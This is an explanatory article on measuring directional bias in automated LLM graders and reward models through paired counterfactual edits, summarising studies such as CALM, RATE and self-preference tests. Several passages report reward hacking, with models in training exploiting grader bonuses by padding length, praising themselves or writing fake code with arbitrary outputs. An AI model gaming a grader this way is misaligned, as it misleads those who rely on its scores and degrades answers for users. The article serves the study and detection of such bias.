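# Detecting directional bias in automated graders with paired counterfactual tests

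## Automated graders, and why bias differs from noise

An automated grader is a model that scores or compares answers, usually in place of a person. Most graders today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, and papers often call them LLM judges. Some of their mistakes are noise, which scatters in every direction and largely cancels out over many answers. A directional bias shifts grades one way. For example, a grader may give answers higher scores because they are long or came first in the prompt. One way to detect such a bias is to use counterfactual pairs. Each pair consists of two versions of an input that differ in a single attribute, such as length or order, and the test checks whether the grade consistently moves in the same direction.

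### What graders do and where their grades go

A grader takes a question, one or more candidate answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) sort graders by how many candidates they evaluate at once. In pointwise grading, the grader scores one answer, for example on a scale of 1 to 10 or as pass or fail. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

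Each form has drawbacks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pointwise scores can miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when the grading model changes. Pairwise grading scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Either form can include aids such as a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria to check one by one).

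Many grades go into benchmarks, the standard tests for ranking models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rubric-graded benchmarks for professional work in law, finance, science and consulting. Safety evaluations also use graders to decide whether a model's output is harmful. Li and colleagues describe general-purpose models that do this by following a written policy, and smaller models trained for the task.

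Grades also serve as rewards in training. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, count reward models among the graders: a reward model is a grader whose scores train another model. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes several answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely in future. Pairwise verdicts can do the same work. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the model writes 16 answers per prompt and the grader compares neighbours around a ring, which takes 16 comparisons instead of all 120. Every answer appears once in each position, so a bonus for the answer shown first cancels out. (A bonus for the longer answer would not.)

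The direction of a grader's errors matters much more in training than in benchmarking, because errors in a reward change the model itself rather than just its reported score.

### A grade as a sum of three parts

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum. In slightly simplified notation:

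S = Q + B(a) + ε

Q is quality, the score the answer deserves under the grading standard. B(a), the attribute effect, is the amount the grader adds or subtracts because of an attribute a that it should ignore under the standard. ε is noise, which varies from item to item and from run to run and averages zero. In pairwise grading, the same sum describes the difference between two answers' scores. An attribute that both answers share equally cancels out, and the order in which they are presented counts as another attribute.

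Nobody observes Q directly, so it is hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good answer, a favoured attribute or luck.

Luck is the easiest of the three to measure, because one can rerun the grader on the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the grader's own majority verdict. A majority vote over 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But the majority verdict can still be biased. One of the two graders gave its majority verdict to the answer in first position on 21 of the 29 questions.

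Adding more items has the same effect. Averaging scores over n questions shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the average attribute effect unchanged. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the grader adds 0.2 points for the extra length, while noise moves the gap on a single question by about 2 points. With 100 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the remaining noise in the average) is 0.2, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be noise. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.02. The same lead is now ten standard errors, and a reader of the benchmark would wrongly conclude with high confidence that the wordier chatbot is better.

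Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive a fuller version of this result. They take n questions, m answers per question and K graders from a pool of K_tot, and they give each grader a fixed offset from the pool's average. The variance of the final benchmark score is then

σ²(question)/n + σ²(answer)/(nm) + σ²(residual)/(nmK) + [σ²(grader)/K] × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

The last term contains neither n nor m. Only adding graders reduces it, and with a single grader it remains at full size. When five models graded one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, three different models took first place depending on which of the five did the grading. The formula measures offsets from the panel's own average, so, as the paper acknowledges, it misses any bias that all five graders share.

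A grader that scores everything half a point too high still ranks everything correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the shift differs between the things being compared. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a company changes its system and the true share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The grader passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If those rates hold for both versions, the measured gain shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.7 but keeps its sign. But if the grader passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, the measured pass rate is 58.55% for the old version and 58.30% for the new one. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of a quarter of a point, and a larger test set would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

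Grading errors can distort a single reported score even when no attribute is involved. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above. They correct for this by estimating the two error rates from a human-labelled sample. The correction assumes that these rates are the same for every kind of answer, which is not true of a grader with a directional bias.

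### Equal accuracy, different direction

Suppose two graders each judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers, with one longer and one shorter answer in each pair. The longer answer is truly better in 500 pairs, and the shorter in the other 500. Each grader is right 900 times.

| | Even grader | Leaning grader |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly picks the longer answer | 50 | 100 |
| Wrongly picks the shorter answer | 50 | 0 |
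| Picks the longer answer in total | 500 | 600 |

Both graders are 90% accurate, so a leaderboard would list them as tied. But the leaning grader is right every time the longer answer is better and only 80% of the time when the shorter one is.

Now use each of them to train a chatbot, which at some point happens to repeat itself for an extra paragraph. With the even grader, the padding wins some comparisons it should have lost and loses about as many it should have won, so training has no reason to keep it. With the leaning grader, every error favours the longer answer. Padding pays, and the chatbot can learn to pad. (Strictly, the table shows only that errors go along with length. Longer answers may also have more headings or more examples, and the grader may be responding to those, which is why the tests in later sections edit the answers instead of just counting errors.)

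Real graders come close to this pattern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) splits the accuracy of several reward models on school mathematics problems by whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 81.2% when the correct answer was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. An older model, DeBERTa, scored 49.5% and 83.7%. Their plain averages are close, at 68.7% and 66.6%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B leans toward concise answers and DeBERTa toward verbose ones.

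Accuracy on ranked pairs is nevertheless the main yardstick for reward models, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, but it predicts the results of training rather poorly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model it trained. In the experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much the trained model improved. These results show that two graders with the same accuracy can produce very different training results, but they don't prove that directional bias is the cause, since a benchmark's questions may also differ from those used in training.

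Agreement with human judges has the same defect and a second one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, but their paper also documents strong biases in GPT-4. The second defect is that the humans may be biased too. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), longer responses tend to get higher ratings in human preference data, and reward models learn this pattern. If the raters in a study favor longer responses, a grader that does the same will agree with them more often than one that ignores length.

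### What training does with each kind of error

The parts of the sum affect reinforcement learning differently. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average score of a group of answers from each answer's score. This cancels a half-point bonus that the grader gives every answer, but a half-point bonus for length still favors the longer answers whenever the group contains answers of different lengths.

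Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference between noise and bias by corrupting a perfect checker of arithmetic answers in controlled ways. Moderate random flips in its verdicts slowed learning but hardly changed the model's final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Passing every answer that contained a certain word did more damage. When the word was "Certainly", the model stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the model learned to write fake code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

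*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, also concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random noise is safer than bias, but it can still do harm. In one cited study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test by only about 4 points, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

Models in training don't exploit every bias in a grader. Wang and colleagues added a fixed bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, to a working LLM grader. In six of eight set-ups, the model in training learned to exploit the bonus, after between 68 and 478 steps. In the other two it never did. Exploiting the bonus could make the model much worse. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training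 with a bonus for self-praise. Length is an easy feature to exploit. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training under a length-biased reward doubled the average length of one model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Bias is relative to a standard

Whether a grader should reward length depends on the task. If the task is a two-sentence summary, every extra line is a defect, and a grader that rewards length is biased. But a longer list of the risks in a contract may be better because it leaves less out, so rewarding length there may be correct. The line between Q and B(a) therefore depends on the grading standard, and someone has to draw it before they can interpret a test for bias.

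A grader's preference can be partly justified by the standard and partly bias. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using a grader that checked each plan against a rubric. The plans grew much longer, and the paper gives two reasons. A longer plan has a better chance of meeting more of the criteria, which the standard rewards, but LLM graders also tend to favor length itself. Goel and colleagues put a strict limit on the length of the final plan but let the model reason as long as it liked beforehand.

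A standard can also be incomplete. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), the reward depended only on whether the sources supported each sentence of an answer. Within a few steps the answers got shorter, because writing fewer sentences is the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. A grader could apply that standard without bias and still push the model the wrong way. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) allows for this by measuring bias as a departure from the judgment the same grader would have given without unwanted influences, without requiring that judgment to be correct.

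The usual names for these biases date from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues described three in LLM graders: position bias (favouring an answer for its place in the order), verbosity bias (favouring length) and self-enhancement bias (favouring the grader's own answers). Their graders were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, so the figures are out of date, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds all three biases in recent graders that handle images as well as text. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether their graders had self-enhancement bias. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, but it also favoured some other models' answers. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that.

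## Building pairs that differ in one attribute

Some attributes are much easier to isolate than a model's writing style. A tester can change the stated author of an answer without touching the answer. But making an answer longer or more cheerful takes new words, which tend to bring off-target changes, or differences the tester didn't intend. If an off-target change moves the grade, the tester will blame the wrong attribute.

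### Labels around an unchanged answer

The cleanest edits leave the answer unchanged and alter only the text the grader reads around it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CALM, a test suite for 12 suspected biases in LLM graders, which includes several such edits. One adds a claim to the grader's instructions that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people think a certain answer is better. Another attributes an answer to someone with a stated identity, such as a refugee or a Muslim. A third reveals the names of the models that wrote the answers. A fourth adds a remark about Assistant A's love of pasta, to test whether irrelevant information affects the verdict.

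Such edits leave the whole answer unchanged, and a program can confirm this by comparing the two versions character by character. The verdict can still change because of noise, so Ye and colleagues ran each unedited comparison twice and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same (the consistency rate). They then recorded how often it stayed the same after the edit (the robustness rate). Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated its verdict 91.5% of the time when nothing changed, but only 61.0% of the time when the instructions mentioned a majority opinion. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.5% and 79.1%. The stated size of the majority made little difference.

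These graders date from 2024. A robustness rate also reflects how many verdicts changed but not in which direction, so a low rate shows that a label affects verdicts but does not by itself show directional bias.

Comparing the two versions character by character can't show whether the grader should ignore the label. If 87% of earlier readers really did find an answer unhelpful, that is some evidence that it is unhelpful. A test with such a label therefore assumes that the grader is supposed to judge the answer on its own merits.

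### Edits that change the text

A rule-based word swap replaces words from a fixed list, such as "he" with "she". *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project, CausaLM, that used rule-based rewrites to study text classifiers. Everything outside the list stays fixed, and a file comparison shows every change. Swaps can introduce errors in grammar or meaning. For example, "her" should become "his" in some sentences and "him" in others, so somebody has to read a sample of the results. Word lists also can't change some attributes, such as how thorough an answer is.

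Adding fake citations falls between editing an answer by rule and having a model rewrite it. In CALM, an LLM invents a book, a quotation or a web address and attaches it to an answer. A tester can remove the insertion and confirm that the rest matches the original. GPT-3.5 kept its verdict in 62.8% of comparisons after CALM added a fake book, against 90.6% when the unchanged comparison was rerun. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was only slightly lower with the fake book than on a rerun (84.1% against 85.6%). Of the three citation types, web addresses had the least influence.

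For attributes that depend on meaning, people can write the edits. Reber and colleagues describe CEBaB, a benchmark for which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the ambience. A careful writer can turn a pleasant room into a gloomy one without changing what the review says about the food or service. But writers may also change other attributes out of habit or because they forget to keep them fixed. For example, someone asked to make a review negative may also make it shorter. A second reader can compare the versions, and a program can count words and headings, but writing and checking pairs this way is slow.

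LLM rewrites are cheap and can change almost any attribute, but they keep the rest of the text less constant than other methods do. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the rewrites. They told it to change one attribute "and change *nothing* else", but it also corrected typos. When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Corrected typos are harder to notice in the output than answered questions.

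Ye and colleagues had five people check samples of CALM's rewrites and used the majority judgment. For every type of edit, at least 98.4% of the sampled rewrites contained the intended change. The share free of any other bias ranged from 90.2% to 97.4% by type of edit, and was 92.8% for lengthened answers.

That last figure matters more than it may seem to. Lengthening the worse answer in a pair lowered GPT-4o's rate of unchanged verdicts from 99.8% to 97.7%, a drop of 2.1 points, while about 7% of the lengthened answers had some other bias mixed in. Flawed edits were thus more than three times as common as extra changes of verdict. They need not have caused those changes, but nobody can safely put so small an effect down to length. The results for tone are much safer. When the better answer took on a sad tone, GPT-4o kept its verdict only 34.3% of the time, far too large a drop for the 6%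 or so of flawed edits to explain. When the worse answer took on the same tone, GPT-4o kept its verdict 98.3% of the time. Together the two results also give a direction: sadness costs an answer points. (Whether it should is again a matter of the standard. In one example Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned against a correct but angry answer because the tone might put users off, which is a fair criticism if courtesy counts.)

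Having a model check the edits is cheaper than paying people, but the checker is often the same model that wrote them. A model that corrects typos without treating this as a change will probably overlook the correction when it reviews its own work. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 validating models with 90 people. Four models edited texts to change their category, for instance from positive to negative, and the validators judged whether it had changed. Validators from a different family than the editing model, with no extra training on the dataset, came closest to the people. Even for the best validators, the estimated share of successful edits differed from the human estimate by 22.78% on average. Models with extra training on the datasets were generally the best at classifying the texts in them but did poorly at judging the edits.

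Those validators only had to notice whether the intended change had happened. Spotting unintended changes is more open-ended and may well be harder. An independent model can still help screen out failures before people read a sample, as long as it does not replace them.

### Seven cues, in positive and negative versions

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used both labels and rewrites in one test. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to biomedical research, and collected one answer to each of the 4,500 questions from a pool of six models. For each of seven cues, they then made a positive and a negative version of every answer, for a total of 63,000 edited answers. Seven graders scored these one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10.

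For four of the cues, a template adds a short note and leaves the answer unchanged. For citations, an LLM chooses where the insertions go. Only the length and tone cues require an LLM to rewrite the prose. Graders were instructed to be strict because scores averaged about 8.5 under a lenient prompt, which left little room for a favourable cue to raise them.

The table gives the average shifts for one grader, Llama-3.1-8B, from a starting average of 5.84.

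| Cue | Positive version | Shift | Negative version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer opinion | Most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | Most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | Known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | Invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" marks | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
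| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Neutral and scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

Negative cues changed scores much more than positive ones for all seven graders. On average, the negative versions lowered scores by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B), while the positive versions raised them by between 0.02 and 0.24. The positive averages leave out peer opinion and author's identity, the two cues that backfired. Including them lowers the average gain for Llama-3.1-8B from about 0.23 to 0.07, so the true asymmetry is larger than the published averages show.

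Part of it may come from the wording, however, because nobody matched the two versions of a cue for strength. "Known extremist" is harsher than "LGBTQ+ advocate" is flattering. The negative citation edit adds a statement that no cited source supports the claims, whereas the positive one adds a single invented reference.

The backfiring cues also show why it helps to compare two labels instead of a label and a blank. Llama-3.1-8B deducted 0.46 points when a note said that reviewers *liked* the answer, perhaps because any note about reviewers looks like an attempt at manipulation. When both versions contain a note, the effect of having one cancels out, so the 1.10-point difference between them comes from what the note says.

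The choice of questions also changes the size of an effect. The extremist label lowered scores by 0.55 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 2.03 points on BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes. Testing only on GSM8K would have shown about a quarter of the effect found on BBQ.

Xu and colleagues also asked people whether the edits had changed the quality of the answers. For six of the cues (all but the source label), raters compared 250 edited answers with their originals on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. Average ratings of overall quality fell between 2.94 and 2.99. Xu and colleagues then checked whether the ratings were close enough to 3 to count as equal, because a small or noisy sample can show no significant difference even when one exists. They used two one-sided tests, which for every rating ruled out a true average of 2.7 or lower and one of 3.3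 or higher.

For length and tone, this is good evidence that the rewrites did little damage. It is weaker evidence for the notes, because the raters saw both versions and could tell that the answers were identical, whereas the grader saw one version at a time. A person who had read only the copy with the bad reviews might have marked it down too.

### RATE: rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to measure an attribute's effect on a reward model's output even though the rewrites are imperfect. An answer either has the attribute (W = 1) or lacks it (W = 0). RATE estimates how much the reward R would change if W changed and everything else stayed the same.

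The naive estimator uses unedited answers. It takes the average reward of the answers that have the attribute and subtracts the average reward of those that lack it. If the answers with the attribute also contain more typos, the estimate includes the effect of the typos, and collecting more answers does not remove it.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each answer with a version in which an LLM has switched the attribute. This keeps the topic and most of the content the same. But the LLM has rewritten only one answer in each pair, so the estimator counts anything else the LLM tidied up as an effect of the attribute.

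In the double-rewrite estimator, an LLM switches the attribute and then switches it back. The tester compares the rewards of the two rewrites and ignores the original's. Both texts have been rewritten by the LLM, so any other changes it tends to make should affect both rewards equally.

Any of these comparisons gives a difference for each answer, always in the direction "with the attribute minus without", and there are three ways to average them (the naive estimator has only group averages to compare). The average over answers that had the attribute to begin with is the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT. It measures what those answers gain from having it. The average over answers that lacked it, the ATU, measures what they would gain by acquiring it. The effect over all answers, the ATE, weights the two by group size:

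ATE = (n₁/n) × ATT + (n₀/n) × ATU

Here n₁ answers had the attribute, n₀ lacked it, and n is the total. The ATT and ATU can differ a lot. Someone worried that a model in training will learn to add headings to plain answers needs the ATU for headings, because training would reward that change.

#### The typo example

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model should not care about at all. Then they planted typos in 30% of the words, but only in the reviews that started with a vowel. Two of the reviews received these rewards:

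| | Review A: starts with a vowel, has typos | Review B: starts with a consonant, no typos |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| First rewrite (attribute switched) | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Second rewrite (switched back) | −5.6 | −5.1 |

With only these two reviews, the naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2.4 points.

The single-rewrite estimate for review A is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. GPT-4o was supposed to change only the opening, but it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose by 2 points. For review B the estimate is −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0. The two estimates average −1.0, which is still spurious.

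The double-rewrite estimate for review A compares two texts with correct spelling and equals −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. For review B it is −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1, and the average is −0.05, close to the true value of zero. The first rewrite of review B made another off-target change, turning the reviewer's girlfriend into an ex-girlfriend. The second rewrite kept that change, so it cancels out as well.

In the full experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

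#### The two assumptions

A little algebra shows what the second rewrite relies on. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts. One part, f(W), depends on the attribute and on things the LLM never alters, such as the topic. The other part, g, depends on things it may alter, such as spelling. Let g₀ be the value of g for the original answer and ḡ its average value after a rewrite. For an answer that started with the attribute:

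- Single rewrite: [f(1) + g₀] − [f(0) + ḡ] = f(1) − f(0) + (g₀ − ḡ)
- Double rewrite: [f(1) + ḡ] − [f(0) + ḡ] = f(1) − f(0)

In review A, the true effect, f(1) − f(0), is about 0, and the typos make g₀ − ḡ equal to −2.0. The second rewrite removes the g₀ − ḡ term.

The first assumption is that ḡ is the same in both directions. GPT-4o must be just as likely to correct a typo when it switches a vowel to a consonant as when it does the reverse. The second is that the reward is a sum, so the attribute has the same effect whether or not the spelling is correct. Given both assumptions, independently sampled answers and bounded rewards, Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are right on average and that their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They describe these conditions as sufficient and don't claim that every rewrite meets them.

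The first assumption fails when an off-target change occurs in only one direction of rewriting. One of the sample rewrites in *RATE* starts from a list of what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do for a student. Asked for a negative version, GPT-4o wrote about what the degree is "unable to" do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the positive version. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.109 − 0.039 = 0.070, which is supposed to measure the effect of positive sentiment on the reward. But the negative version also makes a different claim about the degree, and it may be a worse answer. The second rewrite can't cancel the effect of that change, because the change appears with the negative rewrite and disappears with the positive one.

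The second assumption fails if, for example, a grader penalises an opening vowel by 1 point in messy text and not at all in clean text. If all the original answers are messy, the effect on them is −1. But GPT-4o cleans up both texts before the grader sees them, so the double-rewrite estimate is 0, which is the effect on clean text.

An attribute can also be a poor fit for the text. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes included the words "annoyingly the same size", because GPT-4o had to add a negative sentiment somewhere. In another sample, the original called a fish stew a "great" example of seafood soup but was labeled "negative". The first rewrite called the stew wonderful, and the second called it disappointing. The single-rewrite estimate is 0.002. The double-rewrite estimate is 0.052 because it compares high praise with a complaint that wasn't in the original.

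Two checks can reveal some of these problems. The first compares the rewards of the originals with those of the second rewrites. The two sets of rewards would match if only the attribute had changed and then changed back. Reber and colleagues found that they did not match for sentiment in a dataset of chatbot conversations, which is a sign of off-target changes but does not show whether those changes cancel. The second check resamples the data so that the attribute correlates more and more strongly with another property, then repeats the estimate. When Reber and colleagues made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex as well, the naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed nearly constant, as the effect of an isolated attribute should. They also applied RATE to length, and the section on verbosity bias covers those results.

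### Self-preference: an easy label and a difficult style

A grader can show self-preference because an answer is labeled as its own or because of the text itself. A tester can swap the label without changing anything else, but the text is much harder to control. If GPT-4o rewrites another model's answer, the result carries GPT-4o's habits. Rewriting twice doesn't help, because both versions then carry those habits, which are the attribute being tested.

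CALM avoids rewriting by keeping the answer and changing the grader. Ye and colleagues compared the score a model gave its own answers with the scores other models gave the same answers. GPT-4-Turbo rated its own answers at 6.98 and the others rated them at 6.38, a difference of 9.4%. GPT-3.5 rated its own answers 16.6% lower than the others did. The text is identical in each comparison, but some graders give higher scores than others, and a grader that gives higher scores to every model would appear to prefer its own answers on this measure.

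Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style altogether in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model picked 20 of them, 30 times, and wrote no text of its own. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then graded all 300 selections on a scale of 1 to 7.

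To test the label, Chae and colleagues matched 40 pairs for each grader. Each pair had one selection by the grader and one by another model, with nearly equal scores from an earlier round without labels. The grader then saw every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Naming no model was a sensible precaution, since a label such as "Claude" could also work through the model's reputation. Selections with the "own" label averaged 4.91 or 4.92 depending on who had really made them, and those with the "other" label 4.48 or 4.50. The label was worth 0.43 points and the true source about 0.02. (Matching the pairs on the grader's earlier scores makes a small effect of the true source likely, so that figure mainly confirms that the matching worked.)

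All ten graders scored work higher when it was labeled "own" than when it was labeled "other". Their earlier scores without labels show how each gap arose. Six graders raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under "own", and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under "other". Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but by more under "other". Without the unlabeled scores, we could not have told these patterns apart.

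Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on full-length research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten all of them in a more uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A label's effect can evidently change direction between criteria on the same grading form.

Without labels, self-preference was much harder to find. Seven of the ten graders gave their own story selections a higher average score than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5's gap was 0.86 points. But most graders gave high scores to the strongest models' selections, so a strong model that agreed with everyone else would appear to favour itself. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounts for each grader's severity and each selecting model's quality. The average self-preference was then 0.18 points with all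 ten graders, and 0.003 without two that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. When they kept all ten and let self-preference differ between graders, its average was again not significant, but it varied widely. An average near zero is compatible with some graders favouring their own selections and others marking them down.

Tests with story ingredients don't show what happens with ordinary text. One approach there is to measure quality with outside graders. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 this way and reports that both the style of the answers and the data used in a grader's later training influence self-preference. The result depends on the outside graders, which may have biases, for example towards authority or a certain tone.

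Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, instead compared a grader's own bad answers with other models' bad answers. Their starting point is that a model that gets a question wrong may also be unsure how to grade it. It may then vote for its own wrong answer by guesswork, without any fondness for it. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Find questions on which the grader's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and measure the probability that it votes for its own answer anyway.
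2. Replace its answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and measure the probability again.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. What remains is the extra support the grader gives to its own answer.

Llama-3.3-70B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with an average probability of 65.4%. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers, which must have been about 42%, left 23.3 percentage points. Most of the apparent self-preference was therefore a general difficulty in recognising wrong answers, but this difficulty didn't account for more than a third of it.

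Across 37,448 comparisons that reproduced the designs of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. But the share varied widely. Larger Qwen2.5 models still favoured their own answers on several tasks, while GPT-4, when grading summaries of news articles, was 22.8 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. Most of the models in this study are from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current graders.

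The replacement answers also match the grader's own answers only roughly in quality. Both lose to the reference, but one may have a slip in the last line while the other is nonsense from the start. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the grader, and then with replacements from models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Even so, replacing the whole answer changes its wording, length and reasoning at once, so the remaining preference could be for the grader's own style or for any of these.

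## How much a grade moves under any harmless edit

Every edit changes the wording of a text along with the attribute under test, and language models can react to the wording alone. In one example from *reWordBench* (2025), changing a few words of the input made a leading reward model reverse its preference between two answers. A changed grade is therefore weak evidence of bias until the tester knows how often grades change under edits that shouldn't matter.

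Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how often harmless edits changed a model's answers on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They took 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant and made two edited versions of each. One version swapped every gendered word, and the other reworded a single sentence, leaving gender alone and changing about as many tokens as the swap. They tested two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The smaller model changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording, a difference that chance could easily explain. The larger model changed its answer slightly more often after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the rewording (6.0%). Without the rewording for comparison, a reader would have attributed all of the 14.9% and 7.4% to gender.

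Yang and colleagues tested question-answering models, not graders. But a grade is also a model's answer to a question about a text, so the same problem arises when a tester edits the answer being graded and the grade changes.

In epidemiological terms, a gender swap is a compound treatment, because it changes both the gender and the wording. A prompt can state a patient's gender through a pronoun, a name or a line reading "gender: female", and a model may respond differently to each. So "the effect of gender" has no single value unless all these versions have the same effect. Yang and colleagues ask whether the gender edit changes the model's response more than a harmless edit would, without trying to separate the attribute from its wording.

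### Three controls

The simplest control is to grade the same input again, as CALM did. Verdicts can still vary between runs when the temperature (the setting for randomness in a model's output) is zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four graders ten times each on identical inputs at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of the comparisons between runs on one benchmark, while the highest rate for any grader was 9.7%. An edit that flips 5% of verdicts would therefore stand out from the noise only with the first of these graders. Regrading can't show how a grader responds to new wording, because the wording stays the same.

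The next control adds an irrelevant sentence. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of medical questions. Such a sentence shows the effect of changing the prompt at all, is easy to add, and leaves the original text intact. But it may be much smaller than the edit under test, and it may not be neutral. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, added version numbers and notes about a review committee to the policy that safety graders were applying. Depending on the grader, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the additions made the policy seem stricter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a similar result for placebo labels on summaries, which graders should have ignored. Under two of three prompting methods, their choices shifted noticeably towards one side.

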